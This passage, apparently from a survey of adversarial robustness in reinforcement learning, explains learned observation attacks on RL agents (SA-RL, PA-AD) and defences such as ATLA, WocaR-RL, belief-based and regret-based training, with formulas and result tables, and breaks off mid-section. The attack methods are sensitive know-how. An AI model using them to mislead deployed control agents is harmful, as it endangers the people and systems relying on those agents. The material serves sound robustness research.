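Certificates for whole episodes cover only short tasks and small perturbation budgets, so researchers still judge most defended agents by attacking them. Until 2021, most of these attacks were short-sighted. They selected the perturbation that seemed most harmful at each step, without accounting for whether another would lead to more harm later.

Sun and colleagues use small environments to prove that four common types of attack can each miss the worst case. In a similar example, an agent chooses between an exit, which gives a reward of 4, and a corridor, where it normally collects 8. An attacker can easily mislead the agent inside the corridor and limit its reward there to 2. The best attack therefore leaves the first decision alone and misleads the agent only in the corridor. An attack that makes the agent's preferred action less likely pushes it towards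 the exit, where it receives 4. Robust Sarsa also pushes it towards the exit, because its Q-function estimates the reward the agent will collect if nobody attacks it later.

### The attack as a reinforcement learning problem

An attacker that plans ahead must learn how its perturbations play out over a whole episode, and reinforcement learning is designed for such problems. In their 2020 proof that an optimal adversary exists, Zhang and colleagues treat the agent as part of the attacker's environment. If the attacker shows observation ŝ in true state s, the probability of each next state s′ and the attacker's expected reward are

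p̂(s′|s, ŝ) = Σₐ π(a|ŝ) p(s′|s, a)

r̂(s, ŝ) = −Σₐ π(a|ŝ) Σₛ′ p(s′|s, a) R(s, a, s′)

Suppose the robot on the walkway, whose dock is on square 3, steps the wrong way 10% of the time. If the attacker shows it a 2 when it is on square 4, the robot moves to square 5 with probability 0.9 and into the dock with probability 0.1, so the attacker's expected reward for the step is −1. If the attacker shows the true reading, the expected reward is −9. The attacker doesn't need to know why the robot moves as it does, because the robot's behavior is part of the attacker's environment.

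The proof also keeps the attacker within its budget by giving every forbidden observation a penalty too large for later rewards to offset. With rewards between −10 and 10 and a discount factor of 0.9, any penalty below −190 is enough. The attacker's problem is then an ordinary Markov decision process, so its best policy is the optimal adversary for that agent.

In 2021 the same group turned the proof into a practical attack, in *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary*. Sun and colleagues later named it SA-RL. The attacker is a neural network that learns as follows:

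1. It receives the true state s and outputs a shift Δ.
2. The program clips s + Δ to the permitted box and shows the result to the agent.
3. The agent acts, and the environment returns a reward r and the next state.
4. The attacker records −r as its own reward. After a batch of steps, PPO updates its network.

SA-RL needs no access to the agent's weights or gradients, but it does need the true states, the rewards and a lot of training. Sun and colleagues trained it for 2 million steps against the smaller robots and 5 million against Ant. Gleave and colleagues had also trained attackers against a fixed agent, but theirs controlled a second robot and could change the agent's observations only by moving that robot, whereas SA-RL edits each observation directly.

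SA-RL lowered the rewards of the vanilla PPO and SA-PPO agents more than any of the five earlier attacks it was compared with, on all four robots tested. Robust Sarsa, one of those earlier attacks, made the vanilla Ant and HalfCheetah agents stop moving, which left them with small rewards of 268 and 489. SA-RL made them run backwards, which reduced their rewards to −872 and −660.

The group called the attack "optimal" in quotation marks because a neural network trained by PPO may not find the best solution. The group trained 100 to 200 attackers with different hyperparameters against each agent and reported the most damaging one. Even so, Robust Sarsa did more damage than SA-RL to 5 of the 28 agents in the full comparison. An optimal adversary would do at least as much damage as any other attack, so the search did not find one for at least those five agents.

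### A fragile policy without a neural network

In the group's grid world, the attacker shows the agent a neighbouring square in place of its true one. The agent has no neural network, so any weakness to the attack comes from the policy itself. An exact planning algorithm fills in a table with the best action for each square. The agent earns 1 for reaching the target, which ends the game, and −1 each time it enters a trap.

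Without an attack the agent walks straight to the target. Under attack it keeps returning to a trap, so its total reward falls without limit. (The discounted return can't fall below −10, because the discount factor is 0.9.)

The table has no unnecessary sensitivity that smoothing could remove, because neighbouring squares require different actions. The policy is fragile because one wrong step near a trap loses a lot of reward, and because the agent treats each new reading as correct, even when the last one was badly wrong.

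### Why memory can help

When the attacker's policy ν is fixed, the agent faces a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), the standard model for acting on incomplete information. The true state s is hidden, and the agent sees observation o with probability ν(o|s). The best action in a POMDP generally depends on the whole history of observations and actions, because earlier observations help the agent interpret the current one.

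For example, suppose an attacker on the walkway makes square 4 read as 2 and leaves every other reading alone, and that episodes start equally often on squares 2 and 4. A robot that always steps right when it reads 2 docks at once from square 2. From square 4 it steps right to square 5, reads 5, steps back to square 4, and repeats this forever. Its average return is 5. The best policy without memory chooses left or right with equal probability whenever it reads 2, and its average return is about 8.4.

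A robot with memory can work out that a reading of 2 straight after a 5 must mean square 4. It then steps left and docks, and its average return is 9.05. The attacker gives the same false reading as before, but it works only once per episode.

The group tested this idea in the grid world with SARSOP, a program that solves small POMDPs. The resulting policy needed only eight memory states to remove almost all of the attacker's effect. The robot tasks are too large for such solvers, so the group used an LSTM (long short-term memory) for them, a network that carries a summary of past inputs from one step to the next.

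Memory solves the problem only for a known attacker, and a real attacker can change its pattern once the agent has learned to counter it. In *Optimal Attack and Defense for Reinforcement Learning*, McMahan, Wu and colleagues (2023) show that the agent's problem is much harder than the attacker's. They let the attacker alter the state, observation, action and reward at separate points in each step, and prove that the attacker still faces an ordinary Markov decision process. The size of this process grows only polynomially with the sizes of the environment and the agent's policy, so an optimal attack can be computed efficiently. If the attacker can alter observations, finding even an approximately optimal defence is NP-hard. Without observation attacks, they can compute the best memoryless defence efficiently in many cases.

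The result about attacks assumes finite lists of states and observations, so it offers little practical help for Atari, where the list of observations would contain every possible screen.

### ATLA: training the agent and the attacker in turn

There is no efficient way to compute the best defence, so the group's 2021 paper approximates it by training the agent and an attacker in turns. The method, ATLA (alternating training with learned adversaries), starts with both untrained. In each round, the agent plays a batch of steps against the current attacker and updates its policy. Then the attacker plays a batch against the current agent and updates its own policy.

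Like ATLA, RARL alternates between training the agent and training its opponent. But a RARL agent always sees the true state, so with the opponent fixed it faces an ordinary Markov decision process. An ATLA agent has to learn from perturbed observations, so it faces a POMDP. In the ATLA experiments, agents performed worse when their policy and value estimates were trained on the true observations instead.

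Learning under attack also takes longer. The group trained ATLA agents on Hopper, Walker2d and HalfCheetah for 5 million steps, compared with 2 million for vanilla agents, and often had to reward them for varying their actions so that they explored enough. Training converged reliably, but robustness didn't always rise steadily. On Hopper, the reward under the Robust Sarsa attack fell from 3,181 after 80% of training to 2,244 at the end.

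The group added memory, the learned attacker and SA-PPO's smoothness penalty separately and in combination. The table shows the lowest reward across six types of attack, including SA-RL.

| Agent | Hopper | Walker2d | Ant | HalfCheetah |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vanilla PPO | 636 | 1,086 | −872 | −660 |
| PPO with LSTM | 784 | 1,259 | −513 | −886 |
| SA-PPO | 1,076 | 2,908 | 2,511 | 3,028 |
| ATLA | 976 | 2,213 | 33 | 2,170 |
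| ATLA with LSTM | 1,224 | 3,219 | 716 | 2,485 |
| ATLA with LSTM and smoothness penalty | 1,772 | 3,239 | 3,765 | 4,806 |

Memory alone helps little, presumably because an agent trained without an attacker doesn't learn that its observations can be wrong. Adding memory to ATLA improved the result on all four robots, most of all on Walker2d.

The smoothness penalty made the largest difference on Ant, which has 111 readings for an attacker to alter. There, ATLA without the penalty barely kept the reward above zero, with or without memory. On Walker2d, the penalty added almost nothing once the agent had memory and trained against a learned attacker. This pattern fits the group's distinction between fragile networks and fragile policies, though each entry in the table comes from a single agent.

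In the paper's results, SA-PPO earns more reward than ATLA without memory on both Hopper and Walker2d, although the paper's text states the opposite. The Hopper gap of 100 is weak evidence of a difference, since SA-PPO's reward there had a standard deviation of 791 across episodes, but the Walker2d gap is about 700.

On HalfCheetah, the full combination earned a natural reward of 6,157, compared with 3,632 for SA-PPO and 7,117 for the vanilla agent. On Walker2d, it earned 3,842, about 650 less than either SA-PPO or the vanilla agent.

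### PA-AD: choosing an action instead of an observation

SA-RL has to learn which permitted observation to show the agent. On an Atari game its output is a whole image, so against an agent that sees four frames it must choose 28,224 pixel values at every step. Most of these choices do not affect what the agent does.

PA-AD (policy adversarial actor director), which Sun and colleagues introduced, splits the work in two. A director learns by reinforcement learning what it wants the agent to do. An actor, which does not learn, then searches for an observation that makes the agent do it. Against a DQN agent, the director names a target action â, and the actor solves

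s̃ = argmax over s̃ in B(s) of [ π(â|s̃) − maxₐ≠â π(a|s̃) ]

where π stands for the Q-values converted into probabilities. This is the same kind of targeted attack that researchers use on image classifiers. On Pong, the director chooses among six actions, and gradients through the agent's network take care of the pixels.

For robots, the director outputs a set of motor commands, and the actor looks for the observation that brings the agent's commands closest to the director's. Ant has 8 motors and 111 sensor readings, so the director outputs 8 numbers, while SA-RL outputs 111. The difference is smaller on Hopper, Walker2d and HalfCheetah.

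If the agent draws its actions at random, the director chooses a direction in which to shift the probabilities, and the actor shifts them as far as the budget allows. Suppose an agent goes left with probability 0.5, stays with 0.3 and goes right with 0.2. If the director chooses to shift probability from left to right and the budget allows a shift of 0.25, the new probabilities are 0.25, 0.3 and 0.45.

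If the policy changes in only one state, and its probabilities there move along a straight line, the agent's value rises the whole way, falls the whole way or stays the same. The lowest value is therefore always at an end of the line. Sun and colleagues use this property to prove that some optimal attack pushes the policy as far as it will go in every state, so the director needs to learn only the direction of each push.

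*Understanding Adversarial Attacks on Observations in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes a similar two-stage attack. It first trains a deceptive policy to earn as little reward as possible, then uses PGD to find observations that make the agent imitate that policy. The attack can fail if the deceptive policy relies on actions that no permitted observation would make the agent take. PA-AD's director instead trains with the actor in place, so it learns from the actions the agent actually takes.

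### What the optimality result requires

Sun and colleagues prove that the best possible director, working with the actor, is an optimal adversary for any fixed policy and any budget. The proof is for environments with finitely many states, and it has two further conditions:

- The actor must find the exact solution to its search problem.
- The director must find the best policy in its own decision process.

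SA-RL has an equivalent guarantee that depends only on the second condition. Neither condition is likely to hold in a large experiment. Against undefended Atari agents, the actor took a single FGSM step. For agents that sample their actions, it maximised a simpler objective, the size of the shift plus a score for how well the shift matches the director's choice. The director is also a neural network and may learn a mediocre strategy.

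PA-AD also needs the agent's weights, unlike SA-RL. Researchers have the weights when they test or train their own agents, but an outside attacker would have to craft perturbations on a substitute agent, where the guarantee no longer applies.

PA-AD and SA-RL were both tested on two small control tasks. On cart-pole balancing, they reduced the agent's reward to the same level, but PA-AD got there faster. On MountainCar, where the lowest possible score is −200, PA-AD lowered the agent's score to −199.45, while SA-RL lowered it to −128 in the same number of training steps.

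### Undefended agents under PA-AD

On Atari, Sun and colleagues attacked 13 agents trained with DQN or A2C (a close relative of A3C), mostly with budgets well below one grey level. PA-AD produced the lowest score against every agent. At a budget of 0.0002 on Pong, it reduced a DQN agent's score from 21 to −21, whereas SA-RL with the same number of training steps left it at 20. On RoadRunner, at a budget of 0.0005, the scores were 0 under PA-AD and 43,615 under SA-RL.

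Sun and colleagues suggest that such small changes are enough because DQN training only makes each Q-value accurate, and the values of two actions are often close. Training a classifier, by contrast, pushes the score of the right label well above the others. They ran the same 100-step PGD attack on a DQN agent for Pong and on an image classifier of similar design, each time trying to force a randomly chosen output. At a budget of 0.005, the attack succeeded every time against the agent and 15% of the time against the classifier.

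PA-AD reduced the vanilla agent's reward more than SA-RL did on the Hopper, Walker2d and Ant robots. But on HalfCheetah, SA-RL reduced the reward to −660 and PA-AD only to −356, so PA-AD fell short of the optimal attack by at least 304.

SA-RL is also hard to tune. Sun and colleagues tried 216 combinations of hyperparameters for each attack method against the vanilla Walker2d agent, whose natural reward is 4,472. Only one SA-RL attacker brought the reward to between 1,000 and 2,000, and most left it between 4,000 and 4,500. About a fifth of the PA-AD attackers brought it below 2,000. A researcher who tried only a handful of SA-RL settings would probably have concluded that an undefended agent was robust.

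### Earlier defences under the new attacks

The defended Atari agents were fairly robust at the budget they had trained for. At 1/255 on BankHeist, none of the attacks noticeably lowered SA-DQN's score of 1,237. Output bounds had already certified over 98% of its actions, leaving few that an attacker could change. On RoadRunner, where the bounds certify only about 47%, PA-AD reduced the score from 46,440 to 38,652.

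With a perturbation budget of 3/255, RADIAL-DQN's score on RoadRunner fell from 39,102 to 9,808 under a 30-step PGD attack and to 1,366 under PA-AD. The score of an A3C agent trained with RADIAL fell only from 30,854 to 29,768. Sun and colleagues point out that SA-DQN and RADIAL agents play simplified versions of the games that show one frame instead of four. SA-DQN's version also has fewer actions. Both changes make an agent easier to defend.

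The robots did much worse. Sun and colleagues attacked SA-PPO and the strongest version of ATLA, which combines the LSTM with the smoothness penalty. They also trained new agents, called PA-ATLA, by replacing SA-RL with PA-AD in the alternating loop.

| Robot | Agent | No attack | Robust Sarsa | SA-RL | PA-AD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | Vanilla PPO | 3,167 | 794 | 636 | 160 |
| Hopper | SA-PPO | 3,705 | 1,130 | 1,076 | 856 |
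| Hopper | ATLA | 3,291 | 2,244 | 1,772 | 1,232 |
| Hopper | PA-ATLA | 3,449 | 3,002 | 1,529 | 2,521 |
| Walker2d | Vanilla PPO | 4,472 | 1,336 | 1,086 | 804 |
| Walker2d | SA-PPO | 4,487 | 3,808 | 2,908 | 1,042 |
| Walker2d | ATLA | 3,842 | 3,239 | 3,663 | 1,224 |
| Walker2d | PA-ATLA | 4,178 | 3,966 | 3,450 | 2,248 |
| HalfCheetah | Vanilla PPO | 7,117 | 489 | −660 | −356 |
| HalfCheetah | SA-PPO | 3,632 | 3,283 | 3,028 | 2,512 |
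| HalfCheetah | ATLA | 6,157 | 4,806 | 5,058 | 2,576 |
| HalfCheetah | PA-ATLA | 6,289 | 5,226 | 4,872 | 3,840 |
| Ant | Vanilla PPO | 5,687 | 268 | −872 | −2,580 |
| Ant | SA-PPO | 4,292 | 3,412 | 2,511 | −1,296 |
| Ant | ATLA | 5,359 | 4,136 | 3,765 | 220 |
| Ant | PA-ATLA | 5,469 | 4,124 | 3,694 | 2,986 |

On Ant, with the same perturbation budget for each attack, SA-PPO's reward fell from 3,412 under Robust Sarsa to 2,511 under SA-RL and −1,296 under PA-AD. ATLA's reward fell from 3,765 to 220, even though it had trained against a learned attacker for 10 million steps.

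PA-AD also removed most of ATLA's advantage over SA-PPO on two other robots. On HalfCheetah, ATLA's worst-attack reward had been 4,806, compared with 3,028 for SA-PPO. Under PA-AD, ATLA scored 2,576 and SA-PPO scored 2,512. On Walker2d, PA-AD reduced ATLA to 1,224 and SA-PPO to 1,042. Some of ATLA's apparent robustness was therefore specific to the attacks in its original tests. Both defences still did better than vanilla PPO on all four robots.

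PA-ATLA has the highest worst-attack reward on every robot in the table, but it trained against PA-AD, one of the attackers used to test it. On Hopper it scored 2,521 under PA-AD and only 1,529 under SA-RL. Its lead over ATLA there is 1,289 under PA-AD but only about 300 in worst-attack reward. Under SA-RL, ATLA stayed slightly ahead of PA-ATLA on all four robots. Each kind of agent did best against the attacker it trained with, and nobody had yet tested PA-ATLA against an attack designed after it.

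Sun and colleagues compared A2C agents on the Atari game BankHeist, with the full four frames. With perturbations of up to 3/255, PA-AD reduced the vanilla agent's score from 1,228 to 284. It reduced the PA-ATLA agent's score from 1,076 to 757, and that of an agent with the smoothness penalty from 1,029 to 644. The difference between these two defences is smaller than the variation between episodes.

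PA-ATLA also learned faster than ATLA. On Ant, a PA-ATLA agent trained for 5 million steps scored 2,403 under PA-AD, compared with 220 for the ATLA agent trained for twice as long. However, the PA-ATLA agent's natural reward was lower (3,991 compared with 5,359). Both methods require training a second network alongside the agent, which later defences tried to avoid.

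## Training on worst-case values without an attacker, 2022 to 2026

In *Efficient Adversarial Training without Attacking*, Liang, Sun and colleagues (2022) proposed WocaR-RL (worst-case-aware robust reinforcement learning), a defence that needs less computation than ATLA and PA-ATLA because it trains no attacker. It uses the steps the agent has already recorded to estimate the reward the agent would get under the worst attack, and trains the agent to raise that estimate.

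### The actions an attacker can cause

In state s, the actions that an attacker can cause by altering the observation are

A_adv(s) = { a : π(s̃) = a for some s̃ in B(s) }

Once this set is available, the observations no longer matter, and one can let the attacker pick an action from the set directly. The worst-attack Bellman operator does this at the next state s′:

(TQ)(s, a) = E[ R(s, a) + γ · min over a′ in A_adv(s′) of Q(s′, a′) ]

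In the walkway example, the robot's dock is on square 3, there are drops beyond squares 1 and 5, and γ = 0.9. The attacker can shift the sensor reading by up to two squares. When the robot is on square 4, the attacker can make the sensor read 2, and so can make the robot step either way. When the robot is on square 5, the lowest reading the attacker can produce is 3. If the robot steps left when it reads 3, the attacker can't make it step right from square 5 into the drop.

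Suppose the robot steps left from square 5 to square 4. The current estimates on square 4 are 10 for stepping left into the dock and 8.1 for stepping right. An ordinary backup gives the step from square 5 a value of 0.9 × 10 = 9. The worst-attack backup gives it 0.9 × 8.1 = 7.29.

In the next backup, the value of stepping right from square 4 drops to 0.9 × 7.29 = 6.56, which lowers the value of square 5 again. Each round trip multiplies the estimate by 0.81, so it approaches 0. Zero is the correct worst-case value, because the attacker can keep the robot walking between squares 4 and 5 forever but can't push it over the edge. Liang and colleagues prove that for any fixed policy, repeated backups converge to the value under the optimal adversary.

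### Why a larger set gives a lower bound

A_adv is hard to compute exactly for a neural network, so WocaR-RL approximates it using bounds on the network's output. For a robot, the approximate set contains every motor command between the lower and upper bounds. For a DQN agent, it is essentially the list of actions that Greedy Worst-Case Reward uses. If the bounds are valid, the set includes every action the attacker can cause, but it may also include some that the attacker can't.

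Including extra actions in a minimum can only lower it or leave it unchanged, so the backups converge to a lower bound on the true worst-case value. Loose bounds can make this estimate too pessimistic. On the walkway, they might fail to rule out a right step from square 5. That step has a reward of −10, so the estimate for square 4 falls to 0.9 × (−10) = −9, although the true worst case is 0.

That argument requires exact backups in every state. WocaR-RL instead trains a network, the worst-attack critic, whose errors can go in either direction. For robots, it also searches for the lowest-valued action with 50 steps of gradient descent, which can miss the minimum and leave the estimate too high. It is also unclear how the action bounds are computed, because the paper's appendix describes convex relaxation in one place and PGD in another. If they come from PGD, they might not include every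 action the attacker could cause.

Liang and colleagues compared the critic's estimates with actual rewards under the PA-AD attack during training on Walker2d and Ant. The trends matched, though the scales differed because training normalises the rewards. The critic is therefore useful for steering training, but its estimates do not certify the agent's robustness.

### The three parts of WocaR-RL

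The worst-attack critic learns from recorded steps (s, a, r, s′), including old ones. Its training target is

r + γ · min over a′ in A_adv(s′) of Q_worst(s′, a′)

The second part is a policy loss that favours actions with a high worst-attack value:

L_wst = −Σₐ π(a|s) Q_worst(s, a)

A hyperparameter κ sets the weight of the worst-attack value against ordinary reward. Suppose one route has an ordinary value of 10 and a worst-attack value of 2, and another has values of 9 and 6. With κ = 0.5 the totals are 11 and 12, so the agent takes the second route even though it earns less without an attack. Smoothing the network alone would not create this preference.

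The third part is the smoothness regulariser from SA-PPO and SA-DQN, with a weight for the importance of each state:

w(s) = maxₐ Q(s, a) − minₐ Q(s, a)

In Pong this weight is high when the ball is near the agent's paddle and low when no action makes much difference. Lin and colleagues had used a similar gap, between action probabilities, to decide when to attack. In Liang and colleagues' tests, the weight made both WocaR-PPO and SA-PPO more robust. On Hopper, WocaR-PPO did better than the ATLA methods even without the regulariser.

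### Results and training cost

The table compares WocaR-PPO with PA-ATLA on the four robots. Worst-attack reward is the lowest across random noise, two older attacks, SA-RL and PA-AD.

| Robot | PA-ATLA, no attack | WocaR-PPO, no attack | PA-ATLA, worst attack | WocaR-PPO, worst attack | PA-ATLA, million steps | WocaR-PPO, million steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,449 | 3,616 | 1,529 | 2,390 | 5 | 2 |
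| Walker2d | 4,178 | 4,156 | 2,248 | 2,722 | 5 | 2 |
| HalfCheetah | 6,289 | 6,032 | 3,840 | 4,269 | 5 | 2 |
| Ant | 5,469 | 5,596 | 2,986 | 3,164 | 10 | 7.5 |

Liang and colleagues highlight Walker2d, where they report that WocaR-PPO earned 20% more reward under the worst attack than PA-ATLA, with about half the samples and running time. Their detailed results show slightly larger savings on Walker2d. On Hopper, which took about as long to train, WocaR-PPO needed 2.3 hours and PA-ATLA 5.2. On Ant, the times were 8.7 and 12.3 hours. When PA-ATLA was trained for only as many steps as WocaR-PPO, its reward under the worst attack was 1,987 on Walker2d and 1,765 on Ant.

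This is fairly strong evidence, because the group trained 100 attackers of each learned type against each agent and reported the most damaging. WocaR-PPO had never trained against any of them, whereas PA-ATLA had trained against PA-AD. However, the 178-point gain on Ant is small compared with the standard deviation of PA-ATLA's reward under PA-AD, which was 364 across episodes.

In Walker2d, the PA-ATLA agent hopped on one leg, while the WocaR agent lowered its body. Liang and colleagues suggest the hopping may be overfitting to PA-ATLA's attacker.

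On Atari, WocaR-DQN had the highest score under PA-AD in all four games at a budget of 3/255.

| Game | SA-DQN | RADIAL-DQN | WocaR-DQN | WocaR-DQN, no attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 18.7 | 13.2 | 19.7 | 21.0 |
| Freeway | 9.5 | 10.8 | 12.3 | 31.2 |
| BankHeist | 489 | 508 | 754 | 1,220 |
| RoadRunner | 5,516 | 1,290 | 8,239 | 44,156 |

WocaR-DQN still lost more than half its score on Freeway and about four fifths on RoadRunner. Its training took 18 hours, about as long as RADIAL-DQN's and half as long as SA-DQN's.

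### Keeping a belief about the true state

WocaR-RL learns from true observations, but the trained agent must act on false ones as if they were true. CARRL addresses this at test time by choosing the action with the best worst-case value over all states near the observation. *Belief-Enriched Pessimistic Q-Learning against Adversarial State Perturbations* (Sun and Zheng, 2024) applies the same maximin rule in training as well, and uses the agent's history to narrow down the possible states.

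The agent keeps a belief M, the set of states it might be in. After each action it works out which states it could have reached from M, then discards those too far from the new observation:

M_new = { states reachable from M by the last action } ∩ B(s̃)

a = argmaxₐ min over m in M_new of Q(m, a)

Suppose the walkway sensor can be wrong by one square and reads 3. The robot must be on square 2 or square 4, since reaching the dock on square 3 would have ended the episode. Stepping left and stepping right have the same worst-case value, 8.1, so assume it steps left. If it was on square 4, it docks. Otherwise, it can infer that it is now on square 1 and walk to the dock whatever the sensor reads. A robot without memory that steps left whenever the sensor reads 3 might never dock, because the attacker can make the sensor read 3 each time the robot returns to square 2.

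During training, the agent acts under simulated attacks, and the maximin rule also sets the target for the Q-function. This update is not guaranteed to converge. Sun and Zheng give two tables of Q-values that, at γ = 0.99, differ by at most 10 before an update and by at least 10.9 after it. The WocaR backup avoids this problem because it evaluates a fixed policy, whereas here the policy changes with the Q-values.

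In large environments, an agent has to approximate its beliefs about the true state. BP-DQN uses a recurrent network to predict several possible true states from past observations and actions. DP-DQN, designed for images, uses a diffusion model, a network that learns to remove noise from pictures. The model is trained on clean game frames and turns each attacked frame into several plausible originals. This works partly because pixel attacks produce frames that the game never draws. For example, a white bar in Pong always has brightness 236, but an attack of 15 grey levels changes its pixels to values between 221 and 251.

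Under PA-AD attacks with a budget of 15/255, SA-DQN scored −20 on Pong and WocaR-DQN scored −21, while the standard version of DP-DQN scored 19.3. On Freeway, SA-DQN scored 0, WocaR-DQN scored 21.6 by always moving forward, and DP-DQN scored 28.8. DP-DQN had trained with attacks of only 1/255. Without attacks, it scored 19.9 on Pong and 28.8 on Freeway, compared with 21 and 34 for the vanilla agent.

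Most of the gain on Pong came from cleaning the frames with the diffusion model. An ordinary DQN agent with that model scored 18.8, while the maximin rule without it scored −21. In a continuous grid world, where a shifted position is usually still valid, the agent needed both the belief and the maximin rule. BP-DQN, which combines them, scored 176 under PGD, compared with 46 for the belief alone and −71 for the maximin rule alone. Each score is an average over only ten episodes, and Sun and Zheng left open whether a stronger attacker could exploit the agent's belief.

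### Regret instead of the worst case

An agent that always prepares for the worst may give up a lot of reward when nobody attacks. Belaire, Varakantham and colleagues (2023), in *Regret-based Defense in Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, therefore minimise regret, the difference between what a policy earns without an attack and what it earns under one. Computing the largest regret over all attackers is infeasible, so they add up a simpler quantity at each observation z:

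C(z) = R(z, π(z)) − min over s in B(z) of R(s, π(z)) + γ E[ C(z′) ]

Suppose a car's sensor shows a gap of 12 metres, but the true gap could be as small as 10. Driving on earns 1 if the reading is right and −10 if it is wrong, so its immediate regret is 11. Braking earns 0.7 if the reading is right and 0.6 if it is wrong, so its regret is 0.1. A policy that earns the same low reward everywhere has no regret, so the method balances regret against ordinary reward.

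The formula compares only immediate rewards and then continues as if the observation had been true, so it can miss an error that only reduces later rewards. This may explain why the group's DQN-based version scored only 14.0 on Pong under PGD, where RADIAL scored 21.0. The group attributes the low score to Pong's sparse rewards, though its PPO version scored 20.8.

In a highway driving task, a learned attacker reduced RADIAL's score from 28.6 to 2.4 and WocaR's from 21.5 to 6.2. The regret-trained PPO agent's score fell only from 21.0 to 20.6. But the attackers could alter observations only at every second step in the driving tests and every fifth step on Atari. The robot tests used PGD and the maximal action difference attack but no learned attacker.

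Belaire, Sinha and Varakantham (2024), in *On Minimizing Adversarial Counterfactual Error in Adversarial RL*, replace the worst nearby state with a less cautious weighted average. Their A3B method gives more weight to states from which the observation would have been a good choice for the attacker. A candidate state's score is the change in policy that the observation causes there, divided by the largest change a 50-step PGD attack finds. Two candidates with scores of 0.9 and 0.1 get weights of 0.69 and 0.31. If PGD finds the true maximum, every score lies between 0 and 1, so no state can get more than about 2.7 times the weight of another.

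The approximation's error is at most γKΞ/(1 − γ), where K is the largest value of any state and Ξ limits how much the attack changes the distribution of the next observation. With rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.99, the bound can reach 9,900Ξ, so it is informative only when Ξ is below about 0.02.

Under PA-AD attacks, A3B scored 4,931 on Walker2d and WocaR-PPO scored 3,895. A3B led by 193 to 426 points on the other three robots. Liang and colleagues had measured only 2,722 for WocaR-PPO on Walker2d after searching over 100 attackers. The PA-AD attackers in the 2024 comparison trained for only 500 episodes, so they may have been weaker, and A3B's worst case may be well below 4,931.

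### What each method needs to know

All of these methods need a training environment that provides the true state, but they differ in how they use it and in how much they depend on the attacker's budget.

| Method | Use of the budget | Use of true states in training | Extra work at test time |
|---|---|---|---|
| WocaR-RL | Sets the output bounds | The agent acts on them and learns from them | None |
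| BP-DQN | Limits the simulated attacks; must be known or estimated | Starting point for the simulated attacks | Updates and searches the belief |
| DP-DQN | Limits the simulated attacks; the diffusion model doesn't need it | Clean frames train the diffusion model | Runs the diffusion model |
| Regret-based PPO | Sets which nearby states count | The agent acts on them; also needs estimated rewards in nearby states | None |
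| A3B | Sets which nearby states count | Same as regret-based PPO | None |

A wrong budget can do a lot of harm, as when WocaR-DQN collapsed on Pong at 15/255. The regret-based method seems less sensitive to small errors. Belaire and colleagues report that changing its training radius from 3/255 to 2/255 or 5/255 made little difference. They estimated the lowest nearby reward from just ten random states, which could easily miss the worst one when each state is an image with thousands of pixels.

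### Separating learning from acting

Searching a belief at every step is slow. If pessimistic training makes the Q-function robust, the trained agent could skip the search and take the action with the highest value. Venkatesh, Sun and Zheng (2026) tested this idea in *Pessimistic-Behavior / Greedy-Target Q-Learning against Adversarial State Perturbations*.

Their method, PB-GT, collects data under attack with the maximin rule, but learns with the ordinary update:

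Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′) ]

Here α is the learning rate, and s and s′ are the true states before and after the action. The agent chose a from the false observation s̃, but the update credits the result to the true state s. A deployed agent can't make that correction because it observes only s̃ and has to look up Q(s̃, a).

The attack therefore affects which states the agent visits, but not the values it is trying to learn. With enough visits to every state and γ below 1, PB-GT learns the same values as ordinary Q-learning.

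Venkatesh and colleagues then tested the Q-functions from PB-GT and from pessimistic Q-learning with both ways of acting. The first environment was a 5 × 5 grid with a reward of 10 for gold, −10 for a bomb and −1 for every other step. The attacker could tell the agent it was in a neighbouring cell, and episodes ended after at most 1,000 steps. The table gives averages over 500 training runs. "Own attackers" are three attackers trained against the same kind of agent. The last column is based on each run's lowest result across 21 learned attackers and no attack.

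| Q-function | Way of acting | No attack | Own attackers | Lowest of 22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Greedy | 7 | −612 | −969 |
| PB-GT | Greedy | 7 | −564 | −950 |
| PB-GT | Maximin | −732 | −611 | −848 |
| Pessimistic | Greedy | −15 | −690 | −976 |
| Pessimistic | Maximin | −687 | −435 | −744 |

The maximin rule beat greedy action on the lowest-of-22 measure in 90% of runs with the pessimistic Q-function and in 76% with PB-GT's Q-function. When both Q-functions were used with the maximin rule, the pessimistic one beat PB-GT's in 65% of runs on the same measure. Most of the protection therefore came from the maximin rule, and some came from pessimistic learning.

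None of these agents was robust in practice, since a score near −1,000 means the agent wandered until time ran out. The maximin agents wandered even without an attack. Their beliefs still contained between three and four cells on average, and near the bomb almost any move can look dangerous from at least one of those cells. In 268 of the 500 runs, the full pessimistic agent did worse with true observations than under any of the 21 attackers. Venkatesh and colleagues suspect that a one-cell error is too large for such a small grid, but they did not test a larger one.

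They also gave some attackers access to the agent's belief, the kind of attack Sun and Zheng had left open. The pessimistic agent's average reward against its own attackers fell from −159 to −435.

In the continuous version of the grid, the maximin agent fell behind the ordinary agent by much less when there was no attack, scoring 3.7 to the ordinary agent's 4.1. Against a learned attacker, the maximin agent scored 1.3 and the ordinary agent scored −18.1. PB-GT scored −14.1 under attack. In five runs with the Q-functions swapped, PB-GT's Q-function did at least as well as the pessimistic one when both agents used the maximin rule, so pessimistic learning added no measurable benefit.

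The clearest case is cart-pole balancing, where the highest possible score is 500. PB-GT averaged 134 under a random search for harmful perturbations, worse than the ordinary DQN agent's 300. The same DQN agent scored 500 when it used the maximin rule, with no further training. Venkatesh and colleagues did not test WocaR-RL, which changes the policy during training and needs no search afterwards, so these results do not carry over to it directly.

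The rule made each decision about 34 times slower on cart-pole, though a decision still took only about a millisecond. It also needed exact equations of motion to track the possible states, and these are available for few real systems. In a smaller test with attacks on the pole's sensors, the rule kept the score at 500 under the original attack budget, but the score fell to 140 when the budget doubled.

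## Whether robustness must cost performance, 2024 to 2026

Many defended agents earn less than vanilla agents when nobody attacks. On HalfCheetah, for example, SA-PPO earned about half as much. The SA-MDP theory of 2020 suggests that some conflict is unavoidable, since it proves that no policy need be best from every state under attack. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Q-learning with Bellman Infinity-error*, disagree. They argue that the states behind this result are rare in realistic tasks and that, without them, the ordinary optimal policy is also the most robust one. (This Li and this Zhang are not the lead authors of those names in earlier sections.)

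### An attacker that cannot change the right action

Let Q* be the Q-function of the best policy without an attack. Li and colleagues shrink the permitted set B(s) to the observations that call for the same best action as the true state:

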